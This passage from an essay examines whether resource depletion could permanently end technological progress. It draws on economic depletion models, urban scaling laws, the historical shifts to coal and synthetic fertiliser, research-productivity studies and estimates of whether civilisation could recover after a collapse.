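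The model also has no deadline in the usual sense, because the stock never quite reaches zero and, with a constant *λ*, the invention is certain to arrive eventually. The invention can fail to arrive only if running down the stock makes it less likely. Tainter's claim that innovation depends on affordable energy provides such a link. Suppose the yearly chance of the invention starts at 3% but shrinks in proportion to the remaining stock. If the society still uses 5% of the remaining stock each year, the probability that the invention never comes is e^(−0.03/0.05), or 55%. If it uses only 2% a year, the probability is 22%. Under these assumptions, saving fuel also preserves the ability to do research, which is a reason for caution that the simple version leaves out.

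### When the old stock keeps some value

An invention rarely makes a resource worthless. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) studied a substitute that works perfectly but costs money to produce, while the old resource is free to extract. Any stock left when the substitute arrives is still useful, because people can burn it first and delay paying for the new technology.

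Owners of the resource then face a fall in its price from *p* to some lower level *q*, and they will hold it only if the price rises fast enough beforehand to make up for the risk. The required rate is

*r* + *λ* × (1 − *q*/*p*).

If the invention would make the resource worthless, *q* is zero and all of *λ* is added to the interest rate. If it would halve the price, only half of *λ* is added. With an interest rate of 2% and a 3% chance of invention a year, the price has to rise by 3.5% a year in the halving case, instead of 5%. The 50-year example above is therefore an extreme case.

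Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, shows that a higher discount rate can fail to speed up depletion, contrary to what economists usually assume. The effect depends on the size of the stock and on how much capital the substitute and the extraction of the resource need. For example, a mining company that has to borrow for its equipment extracts less when borrowing is expensive.

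Dasgupta and Stiglitz also compared an uncertain invention date with a certain date equal to its average. If the stock of the resource is large, a late invention hurts, but an early one makes no difference at first because the society keeps using the cheap resource. Uncertainty is then a reason to save more. If the stock is small, uncertainty can be a reason to use it faster, provided that buyers respond enough to high prices. This surprised Dasgupta and Stiglitz, who explain that saving is most painful when the resource is scarce.

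The 2% and 3% example shows the effect for a small stock. A society that knew the invention would come in exactly 33 years would start by using 4.1% of the original stock a year and would have nothing left on the day it arrived. A society that knew only that the average wait was 33 years would start at 5% and still have 19% of the stock after 33 years. No single known date leads to the same plan as an uncertain one. This is a problem for any forecast that assumes a fixed date for an invention, such as fusion power in 2050.

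In sixteenth-century England, coal replaced wood as the forests were cut down. The usual explanation is that a shortage of timber led people to improve coal mining. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, the expectation of cheap coal can instead cause the shortage, because people have less reason to preserve woodland and so cut the trees before they switch. The new fuel follows the shortage in both accounts, so the order of events alone cannot show that scarcity produced the invention.

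### Cities that outgrow themselves

In all of these models, the resource problem is solved once the substitute is in use. In Nordhaus's plan, energy prices stay constant from then on. By contrast, *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) develops an equation in which every invention has to be followed by another.

They compared cities of different sizes and fitted the formula

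*Y* = *Y*₀ × *N*^*β*,

where *N* is a city's population, *Y* is a total such as its output or the length of its roads, and *Y*₀ is a constant. The *scaling exponent* *β* determines what happens as cities get larger. Roads, electrical cables and petrol stations have exponents below 1. A large city has fewer petrol stations per person than a small one, and, as Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There* explains, each of them simply serves more customers. GDP, wages, patents, crime and disease have exponents above 1, typically around 1.2. At 1.15, a city with twice the population produces 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person. The proposed explanation is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another, which spreads ideas and infections alike.

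The growth equation follows from dividing a city's resources between two uses. Keeping one resident alive and housed takes *R* a year, and adding a new resident takes *E*. If the city spends everything it produces,

*Y*₀*N*^*β* = *RN* + *E* × d*N*/d*t*,

and solving for growth gives

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^*β* − (*R*/*E*)*N*.

With *β* below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the output and the city settles at a fixed size, as an animal does. With *β* equal to 1, it grows or shrinks by a constant percentage. With *β* above 1, a city large enough to cover its maintenance grows by a higher percentage the larger it gets, and its population reaches infinity at a finite date.

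It may seem odd that anything could become infinite by a certain date, but it follows from the doubling times. Leave out maintenance, set *β* to 1.15 and start with growth of 1% a year. The first doubling takes 66 years, the second 59 and the third 53. Each takes about 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, here 667 years. In general, a city whose population is growing at a rate *g* has

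1 ÷ ((*β* − 1) × *g*)

years left. Resources would of course run out well before that. Bettencourt and colleagues call the date of infinite population a *singularity*, and argue that a city can avoid it only through a major innovation that changes the numbers in the equation and starts a new curve.

The new curve also has a singularity, which comes sooner. The time available before it is proportional to 1 ÷ *N*^(*β* − 1), where *N* is the population at the start of the curve. With *β* at 1.15, a city that starts ten times larger has 10^(−0.15), or about 71%, of the time, and one that starts a hundred times larger has about half.

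### Asymptotic burnout

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extended this to whole planets. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, since people no longer need to live close together to exchange ideas, and that a global society would therefore also have an exponent above 1. Society would need innovations at ever shorter intervals, but the time needed to produce one could not shrink indefinitely, partly because people have to be educated first. Eventually, the next innovation would be needed sooner than it could be produced. Wong and Bartlett call the resulting collapse *asymptotic burnout*. Missing a single deadline would probably be enough to push society back to a weaker state. They think a new energy source would give only brief relief, because demand that grows toward infinity overtakes any finite supply.

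How close a society is to this point depends heavily on *β*. Suppose a society now has 100 years between deadlines and a key invention takes 30 years. With *β* at 1.15, its population would have to grow about 3,000-fold before the interval fell to 30 years. At 1.2 it would have to grow about 400-fold, and at 2 only 3.3-fold. With the exponents measured in cities, a planet of eight billion people could not reach burnout unless something other than people counts towards *N*. Wong and Bartlett mention the possibility that exchanges between artificial agents could come to dominate the flow of information and raise the exponent, perhaps above 2.

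They treat *β* = 2 as a threshold. Below it, they argue, the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation could survive forever if it met every deadline. Above it, the intervals add up to a finite total, so there is a final date. This is true if the population rises by equal amounts from one reset to the next. But if it rises tenfold each time, the intervals at *β* = 1.15 are 1, 0.71, 0.50 and so on, which add up to only 3.4 times the first. A civilisation growing this way would face a final date at any exponent above 1.

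Wong and Bartlett call their alternative to burnout *homeostatic awakening*, in which a society understands where it is heading and deliberately gives up unlimited growth in favour of stability and well-being. The society has to change course after it recognises the problem and before it burns out, and working out how to do so may take longer than that. As small precedents, they cite the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, the reduction of nuclear arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. These cases are weak evidence that a society could give up growth itself, because in each one people gave up a single harmful activity while their economies kept growing. Bhutan, which aims for "Gross National Happiness" instead of GDP, is a closer match, though they acknowledge that it may be a special case.

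Wong and Bartlett wrote mainly to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. Their hypothesis is that such civilisations either collapse or stop expanding. They say there is no evidence yet for this hypothesis.

### From cities to a planet

The exponents come from comparing many cities, not from following one city as it grows. New York may be more productive per person than a small town because banks, law firms and head offices gather there and serve customers everywhere else. The world as a whole has no outside customers, so it cannot become more productive in that way. It also cannot grow by attracting people from outside, as cities do. *A unified theory of urban living* (Bettencourt and West, 2010) notes that data are poor or lacking for the fast-developing cities of China and India.

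Other researchers dispute the exponents themselves. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed output and income in American cities. He found that city size explains little of the variation in output per person, and that the data are not enough to distinguish a power law from other curves, such as one in which output per person rises with the logarithm of population. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways and found that most quantities rose in proportion to population.

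Two curves that fit the same cities almost equally well can differ on whether growth leads to a singularity. If output per person rises with the logarithm of population, growth still speeds up, but the population remains finite at every date. Without a singularity, there is no longer a mathematical reason for the deadlines to get ever closer together.

World population tests the equation more directly. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with an exponent of about 2 to two thousand years of population estimates. They concluded in *Doomsday* that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. As of October 2026 it is a little over eight billion and growing by less than 1% a year, down from about 2% in the 1960s. With *β* at 1.15, growth of 2% leaves 333 years until the singularity and growth of 1% leaves 667. The equation predicts that the time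 left will shrink as population grows, but it has at least doubled while population has more than doubled.

A defender of the theory could count falling birth rates as a reset, and Wong and Bartlett allow for this when they suggest that a society might reach stability by accident. But if any slowdown counts as a reset, no population data could count against the theory. A better defence is that resource use can keep growing when population does not, because consumption per person can rise. That defence would require rewriting the equation in terms of energy and estimating its exponent from the history of the whole world.

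Such a version would also need a resource. The city equation has no terms for fuel stocks, extraction or prices. Growth fails in it because demand becomes infinite, and a million times as much oil would not change the date of the singularity. The equation is therefore not evidence for depletion. It implies that no finite supply can support growth of this kind, but that is true of any growth that continues for long enough, since even unlimited fuel would produce waste heat.

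### Where the inventions come from

Neither kind of model explains how inventions happen. The city model assumes that they appear whenever they are needed. Dasgupta and Stiglitz treat the chance of an invention as given and state that society cannot choose research in their model. They refer to earlier work in which it can, including some by Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz. If research can raise *λ*, a society that sees its stock shrinking can spend more on research as well as saving fuel.

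The city data suggest that the supply of inventions might keep up, because the number of patents rises faster than population. With an exponent of 1.15, a city ten times larger produces about 14 times as many patents a year and has 71% as long between deadlines. It therefore produces ten times as many patents in each interval, an increase proportional to its population.

Burnout can therefore occur only if one of two further conditions holds. Each successive reset might require more inventions than the last, as it would if research became less productive over time. Or some steps, such as training engineers and building power stations, might take a minimum number of years however many people work on them.

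## Past shortages, the inventions that ended them, and the rising cost of invention

Premise 3 is that earlier societies ran into resource limits and that inventions removed those limits. The usual examples are Britain's move from wood to coal and synthetic fertiliser. Both changes were enormous, but neither came from a single invention that arrived just as supply ran out.

### From wood to coal

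In the 1560s coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales, counting food and animal fodder. It supplied about half by 1700 and more than 90% by the 1850s, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). Land area limits how much wood can be grown each year, and an acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat annually as a ton of coal. Wrigley estimated that replacing coal with wood would have taken about a third of the country's land in 1800, and one and a half times its total area in 1850.

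Half of this switch happened before anyone had built a practical steam engine. Coal smoke is dirty and sulphurous, so each kind of user had to find a different way to deal with it. Householders needed chimneys and grates, glassmakers covered their pots, and brewers' suppliers learned to dry malt with coke, which is coal baked to drive off the impurities. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709, but most ironmasters used charcoal for another forty years because it was cheaper. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much fuel that it made sense mainly at coal mines, where it pumped out water. Sixty years later, James Watt's engines needed about a fifth as much coal to do the same work.

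Scarcity contributed to this, but less than the phrase "timber famine" suggests. Firewood became expensive in London after about 1550, and coal shipped from Newcastle gave cheaper heat. Elsewhere wood often remained affordable, and ironworks could regrow their own. High fuel prices were also not enough by themselves. Kenneth Pomeranz points out in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the Yangtze delta was also short of fuel in the eighteenth century, but China's main coalfields were far away in the north-west, while Britain had coal near the sea.

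In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that coal would be the next limit. Britain had mined 83.6 million tons in 1861, and he asked what would happen if output kept growing by 3.5% a year. It would reach

83.6 × 1.035^100 ≈ 2,607 million tons

in 1961, and total use over 110 years would exceed 100 billion tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that about 83 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons did not expect the mines to run empty. He expected deeper mines to make British coal dearer than American coal, which would end Britain's industrial lead.

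British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913. In 1961 it was under 200 million, less than a tenth of the projection. Jevons was right that growth in coal output could not last a century, and about America. But he dismissed petroleum as too scarce to matter. Oil, gas and better engines let the British economy keep growing long after its coal output began to fall.

### Nitrogen

Crops need nitrogen in a chemically reactive form. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bound in pairs that plants cannot break. In the nineteenth century, European farmers supplemented manure and clover with guano (seabird droppings) from Peru and later with sodium nitrate from the Chilean desert, both of which came from finite deposits.

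In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the world's wheat eaters would outgrow their supply. He calculated that ploughing all the remaining suitable land would feed the growing population only until 1931. After that, yields would have to rise from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre, which would take another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what the world was then using. He said chemists would have to find a way to take nitrogen from the air.

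They found several. A Norwegian plant was making nitrate with electric arcs by 1905, and German chemists developed a second process based on calcium carbide. Both processes used a lot of energy. In 1909 Fritz Haber produced ammonia in his laboratory by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high temperature and about 200 times atmospheric pressure. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team then tested thousands of catalysts to replace osmium, the rare metal Haber had used. Carl Bosch had to redesign the reactor because hot hydrogen made its steel walls brittle. The first factory opened at Oppau in 1913, fifteen years after Crookes's speech.

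This case fits premise 3 better than coal does. One process provided most of the solution, although a company spent years of engineering making it usable, and people were looking for it because they expected a shortage. War then sped up its spread, since Germany lost access to Chilean nitrate in 1914 and needed nitrogen for explosives.

Crookes's deadline passed without famine because farmers in Canada, Argentina and Australia had ploughed more land and tractors were freeing fields that had grown feed for horses, not because of Haber and Bosch. In 1931 wheat was so plentiful that its price had collapsed. Synthetic fertiliser became indispensable only after 1950, as world population more than tripled. Farmers now use over 100 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly fifty times the extra amount Crookes asked for.

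Both inventions also replaced one resource limit with another. Coal replaced a renewable flow of energy with a finite stock. The Haber–Bosch process replaced a small stock, Chilean nitrate, with a much larger one, fossil fuels. Its hydrogen came first from coal and now comes mostly from natural gas. Someone who accepts premise 3 can still worry about fossil fuels, because both inventions relied on them.

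### Rome after the fifth century

The fall of the western Roman Empire is the best-documented case of a society that lost technology for a long time. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), relies heavily on ordinary objects because they show how most people lived. Under Roman rule, even farm labourers ate from well-made pottery, often brought from hundreds of miles away, and kept animals under tiled roofs. In Britain this ended within a few decades of the year 400. People stopped building in mortared stone and using coins, and the potter's wheel disappeared for about three centuries. By these measures, Britain became less advanced than it had been before the Roman conquest.

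Ward-Perkins blames specialisation. A village that had bought its pots from a distant factory no longer had a potter, so when trade broke down it could neither buy pots nor make them.

Roman silver smelting released lead into the air, so the lead in Greenland's ice gives a rough measure of silver output. Joseph McConnell and colleagues reported in 2018 that lead emissions dropped sharply with the plague that began in 165 and did not recover for more than 500 years. The decline in mining therefore began about three centuries before the western empire fell.

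The losses were uneven. Watermills survived and spread, and the eastern empire kept most of its skills. Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi found in 2008 that people in central Italy were taller in the Middle Ages than under Roman rule, which suggests that many were better fed or less exposed to disease. Rome shows that regression can last for centuries, but invasion, civil war and the loss of North Africa's taxes are better-supported causes of its decline than resource depletion.

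### Easter Island

Easter Island (Rapa Nui) used to be the standard example of a society that destroyed itself by using up a resource. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond argued that the islanders, who numbered perhaps 15,000 or more, cut down their palm forest, partly to move their giant statues, and then fell into war and starvation before the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

Two studies from 2024 make that crash look unlikely. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, plots that farmers covered with stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. The gardens covered less than one square kilometre, compared with earlier estimates of about 4 to 21. They could have supported around 3,000 people, close to the number that early European visitors reported. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670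 and 1950, and found no sign of a population crash in the 1600s. The documented collapse began with Peruvian slave raids and smallpox in the 1860s, and by 1877 the population had fallen to 111.

The forest did disappear, however, and rats that ate the palm nuts probably contributed. Without large trees, the islanders could no longer build ocean-going canoes like the ones in which their ancestors had arrived. The Dutch visitors of 1722 described small, leaky boats stitched together from scraps of wood. Losing the forest made the islanders' technology regress, but only in boatbuilding, and the society seems to have adapted.

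### The selection problem

People who point to coal and fertiliser live in a society whose inventions came in time. If a society that failed would leave nobody to discuss it, then anyone looking back will see only successes, however unlikely those successes were.

Suppose that one person thinks a society has a 90% chance of finding each invention it needs, and another thinks the chance is 50%. Two successes in a row have a probability of 81% on the first view and 25% on the second, which favours the optimist by more than three to one. Now suppose that a society that fails leaves only a tenth as many people able to ask the question. Among everyone who asks, the share who look back on two successes is then

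0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.1) ≈ 98%

for the optimist and 77% for the pessimist. The same record now favours the optimist by only 1.3 to one. (The calculation treats people today as a random draw from all who might ask, which philosophers dispute.)

A tenth is probably too pessimistic. An England that had stayed with wood would still have had millions of people in 1800, including economists who could have recorded its poverty. Failures such as Rome's also left records. The problem is serious for disasters that kill nearly everyone, but much milder for stagnation.

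The timing of past inventions could in principle show whether they came easily or by luck. Easy ones should usually arrive early in the time available, while lucky ones would be spread evenly across it. The Oppau factory opened 15 years into the 33 that Crookes allowed, which fits either view. A few cases can't settle how likely the next invention is, so direct evidence about research is more useful.

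### Measuring research productivity

Economists have tried to measure whether invention is getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate of productivity = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers, so it halves if the number of researchers doubles while growth stays the same. The number of researchers here is research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, so a laboratory with a bigger budget counts as having more people.

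Their clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth of 35% a year held for decades, but sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year, or by about half every ten years. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

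*The Ultimate Resource is Peaking* (Kenny, 2023) cites the same study's finding that the number of researchers in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since 1930. Productivity growth has not risen with their number and has recently slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 20.

These figures measure percentage growth, which matters for premise 4. If each researcher added the same number of bushels every year, the field would count as less and less productive, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. A society would need ever more researchers to keep growing at a constant rate forever, but to replace one fuel it needs only a particular technology at an affordable price, and after that the work is mostly construction. Falling research productivity is therefore a bigger problem for the city model, in which each reset has to be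 followed by another, than for a society that needs one good substitute.

### A shrinking supply of inventors

So far the world has made up for falling research productivity by adding researchers. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what would happen if the population shrank instead, as present birth rates in rich countries imply. He assumes that the stock of knowledge *A* grows at the rate

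*α* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *N* is the number of people, *α* is a constant, *λ* allows for duplicated effort and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this formula *β* has nothing to do with the city exponent. The study with Bloom suggests a *β* of about 3 when *λ* is 1, which means that a doubling of knowledge makes the same percentage growth take eight times as many people.

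If population falls by a fraction *η* each year, the flow of new ideas dries up and income per person approaches a maximum. With *λ* at 1 and growth initially at *g*, that maximum is

(1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*)

times today's level. When *g* and *η* are both 1%, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Other plausible values give 1.9. Living standards end up 60% to 90% higher than now and then stay there, while the number of people dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this the *Empty Planet* result.

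A small population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. With the same numbers and a constant population, income per person would also rise by about 60% in the first century, but it would keep rising without limit, roughly tripling in a thousand years. Raising the birth rate would help only if done soon enough. In the version of the model that Jones fits to data, if society waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an empty planet.

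Jones leaves out the loss of knowledge. If people also forgot a fixed share of what they knew each year, living standards would fall, and a society could regress without running short of any resource. He cites Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

In the example above, income per person at first grows by 1% a year while population falls by 1%, so total output is flat before it starts to decline. After a century there are 37% as many people, each about 40% richer, and total output is about half of today's. A society on this path would have fewer people to invent a replacement for fossil fuels, but it would have far longer to do it because it would deplete them more slowly. Jones stresses that this is not a forecast, and mentions that lower mortality, a recovery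 in fertility or automated research could prevent it.

Kenny thinks the supply of inventors is already close to its peak. His title comes from the economist Julian Simon, who argued that human talent is the "ultimate resource" because it finds ways round every other shortage. Kenny uses United Nations projections to put the peak of the working-age population at 2023 for rich countries, and at 2027 for rich and upper-middle-income countries (such as China and Brazil) combined. In 2020, five countries (China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany) accounted for 93% of patent applications by residents. Together they are projected to lose 184 million people of working age by 2050.

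Invention depends more on the number of educated people than on total population, and that number is still growing. About 28 million people of working age had some post-secondary education in 1950, and 840 million had it in 2020. Their number doubled between 2000 and 2020, or 3.5% a year, but Kenny expects it to grow by only 58% in the following twenty years, or 2.3% a year. The American research effort has grown by nearly 4% a year since 1930. For research worldwide to grow that fast, an ever larger share of graduates would have to go into it.

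Kenny also worries about researchers' age. Notable scientists and inventors have tended to make their main contributions at around 39, but the average age of medical researchers winning their first federal grant in the United States rose from 34 to 44 after 1970. Still, he sees no reason to panic, because he expects technology to keep improving, only more slowly.

### Replies

One objection is that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, which many other things also affect. If plant breeders produced better seeds every year but farmers did not buy them, yields would stall and the breeders would look unproductive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) instead counted patents, using 45 years of data on American companies. They found that patents per unit of research input are rising, and that companies that patent more still grow faster.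 The growth that patents do not explain has weakened.

According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an earlier version of the study estimated that the average company's patents per research dollar had risen 50% since 1977, although the figure is too noisy to rule out no change. Because patents can be trivial, the study also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Companies now produce three times as many of these per research dollar. The article blames markets, in which productive companies no longer take business from weaker ones as they once did.

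The quality of patents remains in dispute. Kenny, citing the researchers who devised the breakthrough measure, says that it has been declining. Another study he cites rates the average 2018 patent as less than half as creative as one from 1981. The average patent's stock-market value has also fallen. If the trouble does lie in markets, that is only partly reassuring for premise 4, because a new energy source relieves a shortage only if companies build it on a large scale.

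*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) offers a different explanation. As research expanded, it drew in people with less aptitude for it, so the average researcher became less productive even if ideas were no harder to find. That effect would fade once the expansion stopped. Kenny also describes work by Julian Alston and Philip Pardey, who found no decline in researchers' productivity after allowing for the decades that new wheat varieties take to spread and for old ones becoming obsolete.

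Researchers can also change direction. In Kenny's own example, fertiliser, chemists made ammonia from air instead of looking for better ways to mine guano, so returns to guano research could have fallen to zero without affecting the outcome. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that economic growth has sped up over the long run. Economic growth has sped up over the past few centuries, but the population was growing for nearly all of that time, and Jones expects population growth to end.

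Growth of research in Asia could offset some of the decline elsewhere. China's college enrolment rate rose from about one in a thousand in 1970 to nearly six in ten. The country is set to lose 160 million people of working age by 2050, but its pool of potential researchers can still grow if education continues to spread faster than the population shrinks. The quality of its research is rising too. *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag, 2026) reports a finding by Josh Lerner and colleagues that Chinese patents in several important fields are closer to current science than American ones. But Kenny cites evidence that research productivity is falling in China as well.

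## Whether a society that fell back could industrialise again

Premise 5 would matter much less if a society that lost its technology could later get it back. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that this was impossible, because no species, however able, could develop advanced technology from nothing once coal, oil and rich metal ores were gone. "This is a one-shot affair," he wrote, and he expected the same to be true of every other planetary system.

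Hoyle was answering people who thought another species would take over if humans failed. A new intelligent species would probably take millions of years to evolve, and some new coal and oil would form in that time. But human survivors would have to start with whatever is left.

Metal is the resource on Hoyle's list least likely to be missing. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch, points out in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that metal still exists after people have dug it up. A thousand years after a collapse, people could smelt the rusted frames of skyscrapers using methods from the 1600s and 1700s. Old copper wire would be a better source than any mine, because it is nearly pure, while most copper ore is now less than 1% copper.

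Dartnell thinks survivors would struggle to get oil, because the easy deposits have gone. However, plenty of coal lies close enough to the surface for open-cast mining, in which miners strip away the soil and rock above it.

### How much coal is left

British mines produced a little over two billion tonnes of coal between 1700 and 1850. The world now burns that much in about three months. By 1913, when British output peaked, the total since 1700 had reached about twelve billion tonnes. World reserves, the coal that companies could mine profitably with present machines, are a little over a trillion tonnes. If survivors could reach only one percent of that, they would still have almost as much coal as Britain mined between the invention of Newcomen's steam engine and the First World War.

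In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill concludes that enough accessible coal remains for a society to industrialise again, but that continued burning could use it up. He counts this, along with climate change, as a reason to leave coal in the ground. When his colleague Luisa Rodriguez put the argument to Dartnell in the 80,000 Hours interview, he replied that survivors might have no coal if the collapse came in 100 or 200 years, or if they lived far from an open-cast mine.

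A practical difficulty with MacAskill's proposal is that the most expensive coal mines, many of them deep, usually close first when demand falls. Cheap open-cast mines, whose coal would be most useful to survivors, tend to stay open longest. A gradual move away from coal could therefore leave a great deal of it in the ground but not much near the surface, unless governments protected some shallow deposits.

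### Industrialising without coal

Dartnell's *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) considers the harder case in which survivors have no coal. Electricity would be the easier part. In passages quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines people attaching generators to windmills and waterwheels, then building hydroelectric dams and electric railways. They would need magnets, copper wire and the knowledge that moving one past the other produces a current.

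Solar panels would have to come much later. They need extremely pure silicon, made with much the same technology as computer chips, and Dartnell thinks a society would already need a large energy supply to produce it. Mirrors are much easier to make, and survivors could use them to focus sunlight, boil water and drive a steam turbine.

Heat is the harder part, because making iron, cement and glass takes temperatures well above 1,000°C, and mirrors struggle to match a blast furnace even in a sunny climate. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* explains that electric heat strong enough to melt the material also tends to damage the heater. Burning fuel avoids this because the fuel is meant to be used up. Electric arc furnaces, used for steel by the early 1900s, get round the problem with carbon rods that gradually wear away. A society with waterfalls and plenty of scrap could therefore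 melt some steel without coal, but it would still need fuel for most of its kilns.

Dartnell's main answer is wood, much of it baked into charcoal. Brazil still makes a good deal of its iron and steel with charcoal. A book review in La Vie des idées describes serious nineteenth-century efforts in France and Austria to build a wood-fired steel industry, which lost to coal after transport became cheaper and trade freer. Coal won on price, which suggests that charcoal steel might have lasted without that competition.

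The amount of wood a society can grow for fuel is limited by its land. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reprints Dartnell's figures. An acre of broadleaf trees in a climate like Britain's yields four to five tonnes of fuel a year, and fast-growing willow or miscanthus, a tall grass, yields about four times as much. Coppiced trees, which regrow from the stump after cutting, can be harvested every five to fifteen years. One hectare of coppice provides as much energy each year as five to ten tonnes of coal, two to four times Wrigley's figure for managed woodland.

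Growing enough wood to smelt iron would not take much land. Smelting a tonne of iron with charcoal takes roughly three tonnes of dry wood, so at ten tonnes of wood per hectare, Britain could have made all its iron in 1850 from about 3% of its land. Replacing all the coal it mined that year would have taken between a quarter and a half of its land, even on Dartnell's figures. Charcoal could support an ironworks, but it could not also heat every home, bake the bricks and power the steam engines of a crowded industrial country.

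Wood can also power vehicles. During the Second World War, many European drivers fitted their cars with stoves that turned wood into a gas the engine could burn. About three kilograms of wood replace a litre of petrol, so driving a car 10,000 kilometres a year would take roughly a quarter of a hectare of coppice. That much land would be acceptable for tractors and ambulances, but mass motoring would compete with food crops for land.

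After a catastrophe that killed most people, land would at first be plentiful. Dartnell expects forest to cover abandoned farms within a decade or two. As the population recovered, farming and fuel would again compete for land, as they did in Elizabethan England. Keeping the population small would avoid this, but would leave fewer people to fill the specialised jobs that advanced industry needs. Dartnell thinks the best places to industrialise again would be parts of Scandinavia or Canada, with fast rivers and large forests. His overall answer, quoted in Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

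Dartnell's scenario is a poor guide to premise 5, in which fuel shortages cause a decline over decades and most people survive. Such a society would have used up more of its coal, and it would have less spare land for trees because it would still have many people to feed. But its engineers would still be alive, and it could build dams and railways while it had the fuel to do so.

Knowledge could be as scarce as fuel if the fall were deep enough. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself, and Long Now reports that the toaster worked for thirty seconds. Libraries would help, but Dartnell warns that most books explain how to use present tools, not how to make them. He thinks a guide arranged in steps could save centuries. For example, the Romans could have built a microscope if anyone had told them how to make a lens and what to look for.

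### Estimates of the odds

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have tried to estimate the chance of recovery. The most detailed estimate puts the chance of regaining industry at between 97% and 99.99%, even after a collapse all the way to hunting and gathering. On this estimate, farming would probably return within years, because people in several regions invented it separately after the last ice age. Industry began only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming, so the estimate uses 10,000 years as the average wait, then adjusts for ways the second attempt would differ from the first.

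| Difference from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| A healthier population that grows faster | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | about 3 to 90 |

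At these speeds, industry returns after 100 to 3,700 years. In this model, recovery fails only if a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact kills everyone first. How long humans and their ancestors have survived suggests that the yearly risk of this is below 1 in 870,000, which gives at most a 0.4% chance of failure over 3,700 years. The 97% figure comes from a more pessimistic version in which Britain's industrial revolution happened by luck and recovery could take up to 33,000 years.

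The largest factor in the table, institutions, is also the most speculative. Without it, the combined range would be about 0.5 to 9, so industrialising could take longer than it did the first time. A more optimistic commenter guessed about 200 years in total, arguing that the slow part of history was inventing machines and that survivors would already know which ones to build.

A more serious weakness is that this method cannot produce a low probability, because it assumes that industry eventually arrives. A lack of coal can then delay recovery but never prevent it. Another commenter suggested that expensive energy could keep economic growth below population growth. Every improvement would then go into feeding more people, and the society would stay poor. If there is a 20% chance that such a barrier exists and is permanent, the probability of recovery is at most 80%, however rare asteroid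 impacts are. The person who made the estimate later thought long stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for thousands of years.

### Bostrom's four futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also doubts that a fall would be permanent. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he finds it hard to think of a collapse that people would survive but never rebuild after. He offers little argument for this, and Hoyle describes an obvious candidate.

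| Family | What happens | Where an energy shortage could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humans die out or evolve into something else | Only if it triggered a much worse disaster |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers again and again | Regression followed by recovery |
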